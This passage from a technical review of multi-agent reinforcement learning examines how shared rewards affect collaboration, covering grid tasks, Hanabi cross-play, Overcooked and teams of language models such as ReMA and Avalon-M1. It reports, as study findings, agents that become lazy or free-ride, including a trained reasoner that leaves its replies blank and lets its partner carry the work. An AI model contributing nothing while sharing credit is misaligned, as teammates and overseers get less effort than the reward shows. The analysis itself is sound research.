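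Radke and colleagues prove that the average reward carries less information about what the team did as the team grows, approaching none in the limit. Giving every agent the total instead wouldn't solve the credit problem, because each agent's own contribution would still account for only 1/n of the variance, as in the earlier calculation. These experiments are a less direct test than the credo study, though, because adding agents changes the task as well as the reward, and six agents may need a different plan from four.

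### A gift that the other agent doesn't see

Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, designed a task in which helping does not reduce an agent's own reward but is hard to learn. Two agents move around a small grid that contains a single key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent receives a small reward for opening its own door. If both doors are open, both agents also receive a collective reward equal to the sum of the two individual rewards. To get the collective reward, the first agent has to open its door and then drop the key for its partner.

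Each agent sees only the nine squares around its position. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it, which is why Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a "hidden gift". The agents have a mixed reward, but they have no conflict over the key, because an agent doesn't need it after opening its door.

The methods tested were value decomposition, QMIX, the related method QTRAN, COMA, MAPPO, independent PPO and plain policy gradients, along with MAVEN, which explores more widely, and SAF, which lets agents communicate. All the agents had some memory. After training, every method earned the collective reward less often than agents that acted at random, which did at least drop the key sometimes.

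MAPPO, independent PPO and SAF still learned to open individual doors, but value decomposition, QMIX, QTRAN and COMA largely failed even at that. Malenfant and Richards think noise from the unrewarded agent overwhelmed the value estimates these four methods share between agents. Agents may also have learned to avoid dropping the key at all, because dropping it before using it earns nothing.

Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it was holding the key didn't make any method do better than random. When each agent was also told its own previous action, the plain policy-gradient agents earned the collective reward far more often than random agents. Together with their memory, this information let them connect the collective reward with having dropped the key earlier. The other methods still failed, including PPO, and it isn't clear why its limits on policy updates should matter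 so much. Removing either the individual or the collective reward made the successful agents perform worse, so a purely shared reward would not have worked better for them.

Even the successful agents varied a lot from run to run. The value of dropping the key depends on whether the partner then uses it, which changes as the partner learns. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy update that accounts for this dependence. A version that needs only the agent's own policy, not its partner's, gave the most consistent results, but it requires the designer to separate the individual and collective parts of the reward.

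The task is deliberately small, and Malenfant and Richards acknowledge that a richer environment or a better memory might make it easier. It still rules out selfishness as an explanation, because the agents failed to pass on something they no longer needed.

### Private cost or weak learning signal

Individual rewards are easier to learn from than a shared one, as Du and colleagues note, but they can set agents' interests against the group's. The experiments contain clear examples of both problems:

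| Case | What the agent saved by not helping | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, own reward only | 1 to 3 points | Private cost |
| Cleanup, weight of 0.4 on own reward | Time for picking apples | Private cost |
| Chase, individual reward | The chance to make the capture itself | Private cost, perhaps with too few rewards to learn from |
| Cleanup, reward shared with everyone | Nothing | Weak signal |
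| Lone agent at the switch | Nothing, since it missed out on reward | Weak signal |
| Hidden gifts | Nothing | Weak signal |

We can't always separate these causes by changing how much reward is shared, because this changes both the agents' incentives and their learning signal. If a team does better with less sharing, as in Cleanup, the likely problem is a weak signal. But if it does better with more sharing, the agents weren't necessarily free-riding before. For example, two agents sharing a reward outperformed the lone agent at the switch, even though the lone agent had no conflict of interest that sharing could remove.

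Changing one cause at a time is more informative. Radke, Larson and Brecht raised the cost of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma while keeping the sharing rule and the benefit fixed, and cooperation generally declined, which points to private cost as the cause. Malenfant and Richards kept the rewards the same but gave agents a record of their own actions. Their policy-gradient agents improved, which points to a learning problem. Switching a team from a shared reward to difference rewards is a similar test because it reduces the noise without changing the incentives.

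A designer can also test a trained team by holding the other agents' policies fixed, making the idle agent contribute, and measuring the returns. If the agent's own return rises, after subtracting any penalties that only it receives, it had failed to learn a behaviour that benefits it. If its own return falls while the group's total rises, it was free-riding. If neither rises, two agents may need to change their policies together. For example, dropping a key achieves nothing if the partner has never learned to use it.

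## Direct measurements of whether agents collaborate

Two teams of simulated cooks can earn the same score with very different amounts of collaboration. Each cook might fetch its own onions and make its own soup, or one cook might pass onions across a counter to a partner that cooks and serves them. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) compared two trained teams that both scored 120 in such a kitchen. One averaged 10.23 useful hand-offs and the other 1.82.

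We can't tell these teams apart by their team return, because it depends only on what the agents achieve together. It also reflects individual skill. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests that mixed teams of humans and AI agents may have done well at Dota 2 because the AI players were individually skilled, not because they coordinated with the humans.

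To find out whether agents collaborate, researchers have measured how much one agent's movements affect another's, how much agents rely on their observations and on their teammates' work, and how well they perform with unfamiliar partners.

### Influence between agents

Barton and colleagues measured whether the pursuers in the chase responded to one another. They compared three trained pursuers, which had a shared reward and centralised critics, with two teams that followed hand-written rules. "Chasers" accelerate straight at the evader and can't coordinate. "Spring" pursuers also head for the evader, but simulated springs pull on them, so each one's movement depends on where the others are.

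| Pursuers | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Influence between pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 13.70 | 2.57 | Slight at most |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 | Strong |
| Chasers | 1.85 | 0.66 | Indistinguishable from zero |

The trained pursuers scored far more than the others but had almost no measurable influence on one another. The exact size of their lead is uncertain because Barton and colleagues label the rewards as log-scaled but describe the lead as roughly tenfold, which fits better if the reported numbers are not logarithms. The evader also learned in every condition, so each team faced an opponent that had trained against different pursuers.

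Their measure of influence, convergent cross mapping, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to work out whether one changing quantity drives another. To test whether pursuer A influences pursuer B, it works roughly like this:

1. Describe B's recent path at each moment by its current position and a few earlier ones.
2. Pick a moment, and find other moments when B's recent path was most similar.
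3. Look up where A was at those other moments, and average the positions, giving the closest matches the most weight.
4. Compare this estimate with A's actual position.

If A influences B, B's path contains traces of A's movements, so estimates of A's position from B's path should be fairly accurate. They should also improve as the method uses more of the episode, which is the "convergence" in its name. Being able to reconstruct A's position from B's path is therefore evidence that A influenced B, rather than the reverse.

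The method can give a false positive when two agents both respond to a third. Two Chasers that ignore each other still follow the same evader, so one's path helps predict the other's. To rule this out, Barton and colleagues replaced one pursuer at test time with an agent that moved like a double pendulum and did not chase the evader. Any trace of its movements in the remaining pursuers' paths could not then be due to a shared response to the evader. The Spring pursuers passed this test easily, which shows that the method can detect influence when it exists.

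The result for the trained pursuers is good evidence that a high score doesn't imply mutual influence, but it has limits. It comes from one learning algorithm and ten test episodes per condition, which varied the starting positions but not the amount of training. Each test episode lasted 2,000 steps, but the pursuers had trained in episodes of 25. They had also never trained with a partner that swung like a pendulum, and a pursuer that adapts to teammates that are chasing might sensibly ignore one that isn't.

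Convergent cross mapping may also miss some kinds of collaboration. Pursuers that have learned to cover different parts of the field could help one another without reacting to each other's movements. One pursuer might help another by driving the evader towards it, which the pendulum agent doesn't do deliberately. Influence alone doesn't show good teamwork either, since the Spring pursuers were closely coupled but scored much lower than the trained ones.

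Pursuers that share a reward do sometimes respond to one another. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, the pursuers had become too slow to catch the evader by chasing it directly, and they responded to their teammates' movements.

### Agents that don't use what they see

An agent that ignores its observations can't respond to its teammates while it acts. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, looked for such agents in a game that seems to require attention to others. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. Each agent sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step. All four receive the same reward, which depends on how accurate their predictions are.

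Tessera and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which observed nothing, not even their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules:

| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two fixed-rule partners |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sighted, without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
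| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can do well because they settle on fixed patterns while they train together. If one agent nearly always plays action 3, the others can learn from the reward alone to predict that action, without observing it.

The sighted agents relied on conventions like this too. Tessera and colleagues measured the mutual information between observations O and actions A,

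I(O; A) = Σ p(o, a) · log[p(o, a) / (p(o)p(a))],

which is zero when an agent's actions don't depend on what it observes. It was low for the sighted agents, as was the corresponding figure for memory. When the partners changed, being able to see gave them almost no advantage over the blind agents.

Tessera and colleagues next trained new agents alongside two fixed-rule partners from the start. A partner might repeat the sequence 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, beginning each episode at a random point. Agents with memory learned to recognise where their partners were in the cycle and predict what came next. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents couldn't predict these partners. The successful agents' actions depended much more on what they had seen than in the original game, where agents had probably ignored their observations because they could score well without them.

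Whether the original agents collaborated depends on whether collaboration requires adapting during play or only during training. They adapted to one another during training, and this raised the team return. But the blind agents couldn't adapt during play, and the sighted ones hardly did. Tessera and colleagues tested only independent learners with separate networks. Centralised critics might change what such agents learn, but wouldn't give the agents any new information during play.

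A similar shortcut weakens the evidence from the StarCraft tasks in which teams trained on a shared reward did so well. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and a label identifying the unit they controlled. These policies couldn't see allies or enemies, so they could only learn a timed sequence of actions. On several maps, they won as often as policies with normal observations. They usually did worse on harder maps, but some still won often. At least one of them performed well on 10 of the 14 maps.

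The shortcut works because each of these maps always starts with the same units in the same places. Agents can learn a coordinated plan, such as attacking enemies together one at a time, and then repeat nearly the same actions every time. Success without observations doesn't prove that ordinary agents ignore theirs. But Ellis and colleagues also found that they could predict a trained QMIX team's value estimates from the time step alone, with errors of about 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode.

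SMACv2, the replacement for the SMAC benchmark, randomises the units and their starting positions. Policies given only the time step and the agent's label did not learn to play well on any of its maps, while QMIX and MAPPO did well on some.

Ellis and colleagues also designed a harder version in which agents need information from one another. Six agents fight five enemies, and only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. The agents have no communication channel, so they can share what they know only through their behaviour. Teams came close to solving some maps when every agent could see every enemy within range, but they struggled to reach even a modest win rate with the restricted view, although the agents still shared a reward.

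In SMACv2, Tessera and colleagues found that the mutual information between observations and actions was about 22% of its maximum, and between memory and actions about 33%. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the figures were 69% and 32%. An agent's observations include enemies and terrain as well as teammates, so a high figure doesn't show that it responds to its team. A figure can also be low because the same action is right in most situations.

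### Reliance on teammates' work

Biswas and colleagues measured something closer to teamwork by tracking whether one agent's work made another's possible. They used Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, and they share the reward for every soup, so their interests don't conflict.

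The measure describes each action by the conditions it needs and the conditions it creates. Putting an onion on a counter, for example, creates the condition "onion on counter", which a partner needs in order to pick it up there. Agent i depends on agent j if something j did at time t created what i needed at a later time t + k:

add(aⱼ, t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ, t + k).

Biswas and colleagues call a hand-off constructive if the object ends up contributing to the goal and the cooks aren't just passing it back and forth, so giving a partner an onion and then taking it back doesn't count.

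They tested agents from four training methods in two kitchens. In one, a barrier separates the cooks, so neither can make a soup alone. In the other, each cook can reach everything, but passing onions over the central counter saves a long walk. Each agent first played with a copy of itself:

| Method | Score, teamwork optional | Constructive hand-offs | Score, teamwork required | Constructive hand-offs |
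|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 200 | 30.43 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 140 | 29.5 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 100 | 22.87 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 80 | 16.0 |

Scores with human partners followed the same pattern. The correlation between score and constructive hand-offs was 0.81 in the kitchen that required teamwork and 0.19 in the one that didn't. The high correlation is partly built into the task, since cooks on opposite sides of a barrier can't deliver a soup without passing something across. The low correlation is more informative because it shows that the score is a poor measure of teamwork when one cook can manage alone.

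The agents also tended to ignore offers of help. In the kitchen where teamwork was optional, Biswas and colleagues paired them with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for them. MEP agents left about 76% of these offers untouched and COLE agents about 89%. HSP and FCP agents accepted none and scored nothing. With human partners, agents in this kitchen ignored 70% to 98% of offers, depending on the method, compared with 37% to 41% where teamwork was required. The rates with human partners may be somewhat too high, because a person may put an onion down just to free their hands.

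All four methods train an agent with varied partners to prepare it for strangers, so the agents' poor response to offers is surprising. One possible reason is that cooks rarely try passing things while training in this kitchen. Biswas and colleagues point to the shadowed equilibrium problem, another name for the trap in the climbing game, where a good joint strategy looks bad until both agents adopt it.

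In a preliminary experiment, FCP, MEP and HSP agents received a bonus for constructive hand-offs during training. Hand-offs increased steadily, while the task score stayed about the same. This shows that the agents could learn to work together when rewarded for it. But if collaboration means adapting in ways that raise the team return, hand-offs that leave the score unchanged don't clearly qualify. Measuring hand-offs also misses useful behaviour that involves no object, such as stepping aside to let a partner through.

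### Cross-play and Hanabi

Testing an agent with a new partner shows whether it can coordinate with others or has only learned its training partner's habits. Researchers call a game between agents that trained together self-play, and a game between agents from separate training runs cross-play. If J is the expected return and each run produces a first and a second player, the cross-play score for runs A and B is

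½ · [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers. But agents from different training runs usually settle on different levers, so when paired they earn only about 0.11 points on average. Two strangers would do best to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

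Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. They try to play the cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. Agents that train together can give hints secret meanings. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

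Their remedy, Other-Play, gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game. A code based on a particular colour then stops working, because what one agent treats as red may be blue to the other. Formally, Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game's rules unchanged. Hu and colleagues added it to SAD, then a leading method for Hanabi. They also tested an auxiliary task, in which agents learn to predict whether their own cards are playable:

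| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so anyone who looked only at the team return would have missed a nearly ninefold difference in how well the agents played with unfamiliar partners.

SAD agents do collaborate with their own partners, despite their low cross-play scores, because nobody can score 24 at Hanabi without using information from other players. But their collaboration depends on a private code, so they fail claim 5, that collaborative behaviour persists with new partners.

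Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so scoring well with similar agents did not guarantee scoring well with people.

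### What later methods improved

Other-Play did less well with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play, and 12.18 in games that included a bot trained to imitate humans. The paper's own method starts with agents that use no conventions and then builds up their skill in stages. It greatly reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, and its agents also scored higher with the human-like bot.

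*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports even better results from a much simpler change. The team trained Hanabi agents with ordinary independent PPO and a shared reward. PPO usually includes a small entropy bonus, which keeps an agent's choices varied during training. Forkel and colleagues raised the weight on this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, or to 0.08 for five players. After training, the agents always took the action to which their policy gave the highest probability.

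| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

This is important evidence in favour of shared rewards. The agents had the same reward and observations in both conditions, so neither the reward nor the observations can explain why the low-entropy agents did so badly with strangers.

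An example from Forkel and colleagues shows why entropy helps. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game with 1 point. Agents that train together use the light and earn 10, but "on" may come to mean a cat in half of the training runs and a dog in the other half. Agents with opposite codes lose 10 points when they are paired. Showing the pet earns 7 with any sensible partner. When a large entropy bonus makes both agents' choices fairly random, neither code becomes reliable enough for the agents to learn it, and they learn to show the pet instead.

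This remedy does not always work. If Alice loses 8 points for showing the pet, doing so is still the best plan that works with strangers, with a net gain of 2 points. But Bob guesses so randomly during training that she learns to end the game for 1 point rather than risk losing 8. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in Yokai, another cooperative game with hidden information. Cross-play matched self-play only when the entropy bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn.

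Most of these tests pair agents that differ only in their random starting point, or sometimes in their network's design, but real partners would differ in more ways. To check how much this matters, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the code. They discarded the 11 versions that did poorly in self-play. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 in cross-play with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The usual test seems reasonable for this method and game, but all the partners had used Other-Play, so the result doesn't show how such agents would do with people.

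### Human partners in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested agents with 60 people in five Overcooked kitchens. Some agents had trained only with themselves (self-play), some in a small population of agents, and some with a model of human play. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used some of these games to build the model for training and the rest to build a separate model for testing the agents. When playing with people, the agents that had trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, they scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01).

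Carroll and colleagues found this advantage after leaving out games in which people didn't seriously try to do the task, often because they were testing how the agent would react. With those games included, the difference from self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The agents' mistakes show that they had not learned to adapt to their human partners. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot. If their human partner filled the bottom one, they waited for a soup that wasn't coming. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an FCP agent made its human partner's tomato soups worthless by adding onions.

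Training with a competent partner can also produce lazy agents. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents with the human model from the start, the agents in most kitchens never learned to play well and left the model to earn the reward. They solved this by first training the agents with copies of themselves, then gradually introducing the human model. They didn't need to do this in the kitchen where neither cook could make a soup alone.

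Later agents have done better with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent to work with several conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the CoMeDi agent was the only one of four to score significantly more with human partners than an expert human did. The paper attributes this partly to CoMeDi having discovered several conventions that people use.

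### Partners with different interests

Unfamiliar agents may also have different goals. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, trained groups of agents in 21 games and then placed them with agents they had not trained with in over 80 test situations. They trained three kinds of agent on individual rewards and, except in purely competitive games, a "prosocial" version of each on the group's average reward.

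Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the self-interested ones. Some prosocial agents did about as well as self-interested ones during training in two games, one of them a version of the stag hunt, where cooperating benefits an agent only if others cooperate too. But when they played with unfamiliar agents, their scores fell closer to those of agents that acted at random. They had trained only with partners that cooperated, so defectors could exploit them.

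These tests are harder for prosocial agents than the Hanabi tests are for SAD agents, because they change the incentives as well as the partners. The score also includes only the tested agents' rewards. Unfamiliar partners usually earned more with prosocial agents than with self-interested ones, as one would expect from agents trained to value everyone's reward.

Sharing rewards also clearly helped in a version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, where only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than agents that acted at random. But in two games about running chemical reactions and in the cooking games, the prosocial agents did poorly even with their training partners. Leibo and colleagues see signs of lazy agents there, though the self-interested agents didn't learn the cooking games either.

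### Teams that win without interacting

A team that wins without interacting arguably has no need to collaborate if its task won't change. Agents that work separately don't have to wait for one another, and one agent's mistake does less damage to the others' work. In the optional-teamwork kitchen, Biswas and colleagues increased hand-offs without raising the score, so the extra teamwork had no obvious value there. And if a fixed sequence of moves wins a StarCraft battle every time, a more responsive team can't win more often.

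But a team with a good score might still do better by collaborating. The penalty game's payoff of 2 might have looked respectable to someone who didn't know that 10 was possible. Barton and colleagues' pursuers scored far more than the two hand-written teams, but without a comparison team that surrounded the evader, we don't know what the pursuers would have scored if they had also learned to do so.

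The reply also holds only while conditions stay the same. Tessera and colleagues' agents had no need to watch their partners until two of them changed, when their scores fell by about half. The timed StarCraft policies needed no observations until Ellis and colleagues randomised the units and their positions. A designer who expects either kind of change has a reason to train for collaboration before scores fall.

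When people are on the team, they may adapt to an agent that doesn't adapt to them. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned their agent's habits during a game, such as the route it stuck to when carrying a finished soup, and kept out of its way. The team's score then partly measures how well the people adapted.

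## Language models trained on one shared reward

Copies of a language model can work as a team, with one planning, another calculating and a third checking the result. Developers have mostly coordinated such teams through written instructions, but Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would increasingly train models to coordinate instead. Some developers now train every agent on a single score for the team's result.

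### From one score to every agent's update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, turns a team's score into an advantage as follows:

1. The team attempts the same task several times.
2. Each attempt i earns one score, Rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
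4. Every token that any agent wrote during attempt i receives the advantage Aᵢ. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1 point, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. A teammate's blank reply in a successful attempt therefore gets the same 1.73 as the plan that solved the problem, and a correct calculation in a failed attempt gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

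As with any shared reward, these errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, so the method doesn't itself favour idle agents. But it discourages idleness only if idleness makes the team do worse, and even then the signal is noisy.

In the next two systems, all the agents also share the same network weights, so each update affects every role. The agents differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and written so far.

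### A reasoner that stopped contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* examines ReMA, a method that trains a planner and a reasoner to solve maths problems together. The planner proposes steps and monitors progress, the reasoner does the calculations, and they take turns. Only the final answer earns a reward. Taking turns might discourage laziness, because the planner has to build on what the reasoner has just written.

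However, the trained reasoner often left its replies blank or repeated what the planner had said. In one example, the pair had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoner's reply was blank, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. A pair trained with the paper's own method divided the work. Its planner asked the reasoner to count the letters, the reasoner found both repetitions, and they reached the correct answer of 1,260.

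To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model from using one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. Under ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. These are the pair's scores on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Planner and reasoner | Score |
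|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA and told not to give trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Trained with the paper's remedy | 78.4 |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 amounts to only three problems, so it is weak evidence that training made the pair worse. ReMA raised the pair's average score across seven maths benchmarks from 50.2 to 52.0. But the same model trained to work alone averaged 55.1, so it did better without being divided into two roles. With the remedy, the pair averaged 58.4.

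The reasoner is a lazy agent, like those in Sunehag and colleagues' mazes, and not a free-rider, because a useful reply costs it nothing.

### Dividing by the number of turns

The paper traces part of the problem to ReMA's loss, the formula that the training algorithm optimises. If an attempt has T turns, the loss divides each turn's contribution by T, to keep long conversations from dominating the update. Turn t then pushes the policy by

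gₜ = Zₜ / T,

where Zₜ is the push it would have given without the division. Here is the effect on a two-turn and a six-turn solution, using the advantages from the earlier example:

| | Two turns | Six turns |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each turn | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Advantage per turn after a success | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Advantage per turn after a failure | −0.29 | −0.10 |

Suppose the planner has already found the right answer. The reasoner can leave its reply blank, which ends the attempt after two turns, or check the work in a conversation that lasts six. Both attempts earn the same reward, but the blank reply gets three times as much reinforcement as the first step of the check. The paper's theorem shows that, in general, the shorter attempt has the stronger effect on the policy unless Zₜ, the push before it is divided by the attempt's length, is larger for the longer attempt by at least the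 ratio of the two lengths, which is three in this example.

The paper's formula implies that the division makes the penalty for short failures heavier, not lighter as the paper says. Each turn of a two-turn failure gets three times the penalty of a turn in a six-turn failure. The division therefore favours short conversations when an attempt is heading for success, and long ones when it is heading for failure. These two effects partly offset each other because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If the agents chose between a short and a long conversation at the start, the short one would become more likely only if it succeeded more often, with or without the division. The theorem therefore only partly explains why the reasoner went quiet.

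Experiments give this some support. During the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others. The remedy removes the division, adds a reward for messages that influence what comes next, and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, with a bonus when this helps. Restoring the division lowered the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 52.3 to 47.9. Dropping the reward for influence instead lowered it to 45.3.

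These comparisons suggest that ReMA's poor results come partly from its loss. However, they measure scores rather than how much the reasoner contributed, and none of them tests a plain shared reward with only the division by T removed. Designers can remove this division and still give both agents the same score, so it is separate from the shared reward. A single model trained on multi-turn conversations with the same loss would have the same bias.

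### Nine agents with one advantage

*Avalon-M1* is the strongest evidence that a shared advantage can train a working team of language models. Each team has a lead agent, called the CEO, and up to eight specialists that the CEO hires. The agents share files and a message board, and can read everything their teammates have written. The model trained for 200 steps on 147 environments, including software projects, scientific problems and betting simulations. Each attempt's reward was the total that all the agents earned, and every token from every agent received the same advantage.

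But the designers combined the task reward with a time limit, which started at two hours and rose to just over five during training. A shared reward by itself gives a team no reason to finish sooner, so one agent working through a long task could earn as much as nine working in parallel. With a time limit, a team that divides the work well can pass more tests before time runs out.

The designers also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their allowance, so the number of specialists in a team is not evidence that the CEO found them useful. Specialists could have been idle, because the penalty depended on how many the CEO hired, not on what they did.

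Training on one shared advantage took a lot of data to average out the noise. An episode could run to millions of tokens, most of which had little to do with the result. By the end, each update used about 14,400 attempts, in 900 groups of 16. *Avalon-M1* acknowledges that the method may not scale to hundreds of agents.

### How much the team added

During training, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers four team sizes, including one agent working alone, so part of the rise reflects individual skill.

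Avalon-M1's trained model scored higher in a team with up to eight hires than it did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Two other models, including one built from the same base model, scored lower in the same kind of team than they did alone. This suggests that the training helped Avalon-M1's model use teammates, although the other models may have been less familiar with the tools.

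A team also writes several times as much text as a single agent, which can improve answers without any collaboration. *Avalon-M1* tested this in two ways. In one test, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as much as the eight-hire team. In the other, eight agents worked separately, and the model then chose one of their answers. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, as much text as the team | Eight separate agents | Team of up to eight hires |
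|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Coding (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, letting one agent work for longer achieved about four fifths of the gain. The eight separate agents scored within a point of the team on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from doing more work, not from the agents' interaction. On the professional tasks, however, the team beat both alternatives.

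Teams didn't help with coding overall. Of the 51 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, a single agent solved 14, a team of up to two hires solved 18, and the eight-hire team solved 12. *Avalon-M1* cites an observation by Anthropic's researchers that most coding work has too many dependencies between its parts to suit a team of agents.

Collaboration had a clearer effect on speed. *Avalon-M1* estimated how long each method would take from its longest chain of dependent steps. The team took about a third as long as the single agent writing as much text, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents, with similar average scores. One would expect this improvement, since the time limit rewarded the team for getting more done per hour.

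### Reviews and offers of help

Two behaviours that earned no reward of their own also became more common during training. The share of attempts in which at least one agent reviewed a teammate's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%.

The average attempt also grew from 1.3 hours to 2.5, so agents had more time to review or offer help at least once. Length doesn't explain all of the increase in reviews, because the amount of text agents wrote and read for reviews per hour of work roughly tripled. The figure for offers of help isn't adjusted for length, so it may overstate the change.

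Some reviews clearly affected the work. In one task, a specialist designed a diffraction grating and reported a score of 0.168 on the main criterion. Another specialist recalculated every case and got 0.0015, and the first then found a bug in its own code. In a betting task, an analyst tested a colleague's prediction model on past data and found that it lost money, and the CEO stopped the betting. Reviews could also be wrong. One agent mistook a ring of four carbon atoms in a molecule for a ring of three and wrongly corrected a colleague's description, and the colleague had to point out the error.

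Teams also changed how they divided software projects. Early in training, 71% of opening plans gave each specialist a different component to build, but that share later fell to 36%. The share of plans in which one agent did most of the building while others tested and reviewed rose from 22% to 49%. In teams with a lead engineer, specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as any other teammate's. The specialists were using what they could see of one another, unlike the agents in Tessera and colleagues' prediction game.

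It is harder to show that these habits raised the team's score. Attempts with a moderate amount of coordination earned more than attempts with very little or a lot, but harder problems may call for more coordination. The habits may also come partly from the model's earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from 38,374 examples produced by another language model, and its original training text presumably contained many descriptions of human offices. The designers had also supplied the CEO role and the message board.

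Even so, *Avalon-M1* and ReMA had very different results with the same kind of flat advantage. Comparing them shows that agents can learn to work together without an estimate of each one's contribution. It doesn't show why the results differed, because the two differ in model size, tasks, time pressure and the amount of data per update.

### Games with private payoffs

A model that cooperates during training may not cooperate when the incentives change. *Avalon-M1* tested the model at ten points between steps 50 and 200, on games it had not been trained on and in which each agent had its own payoff.

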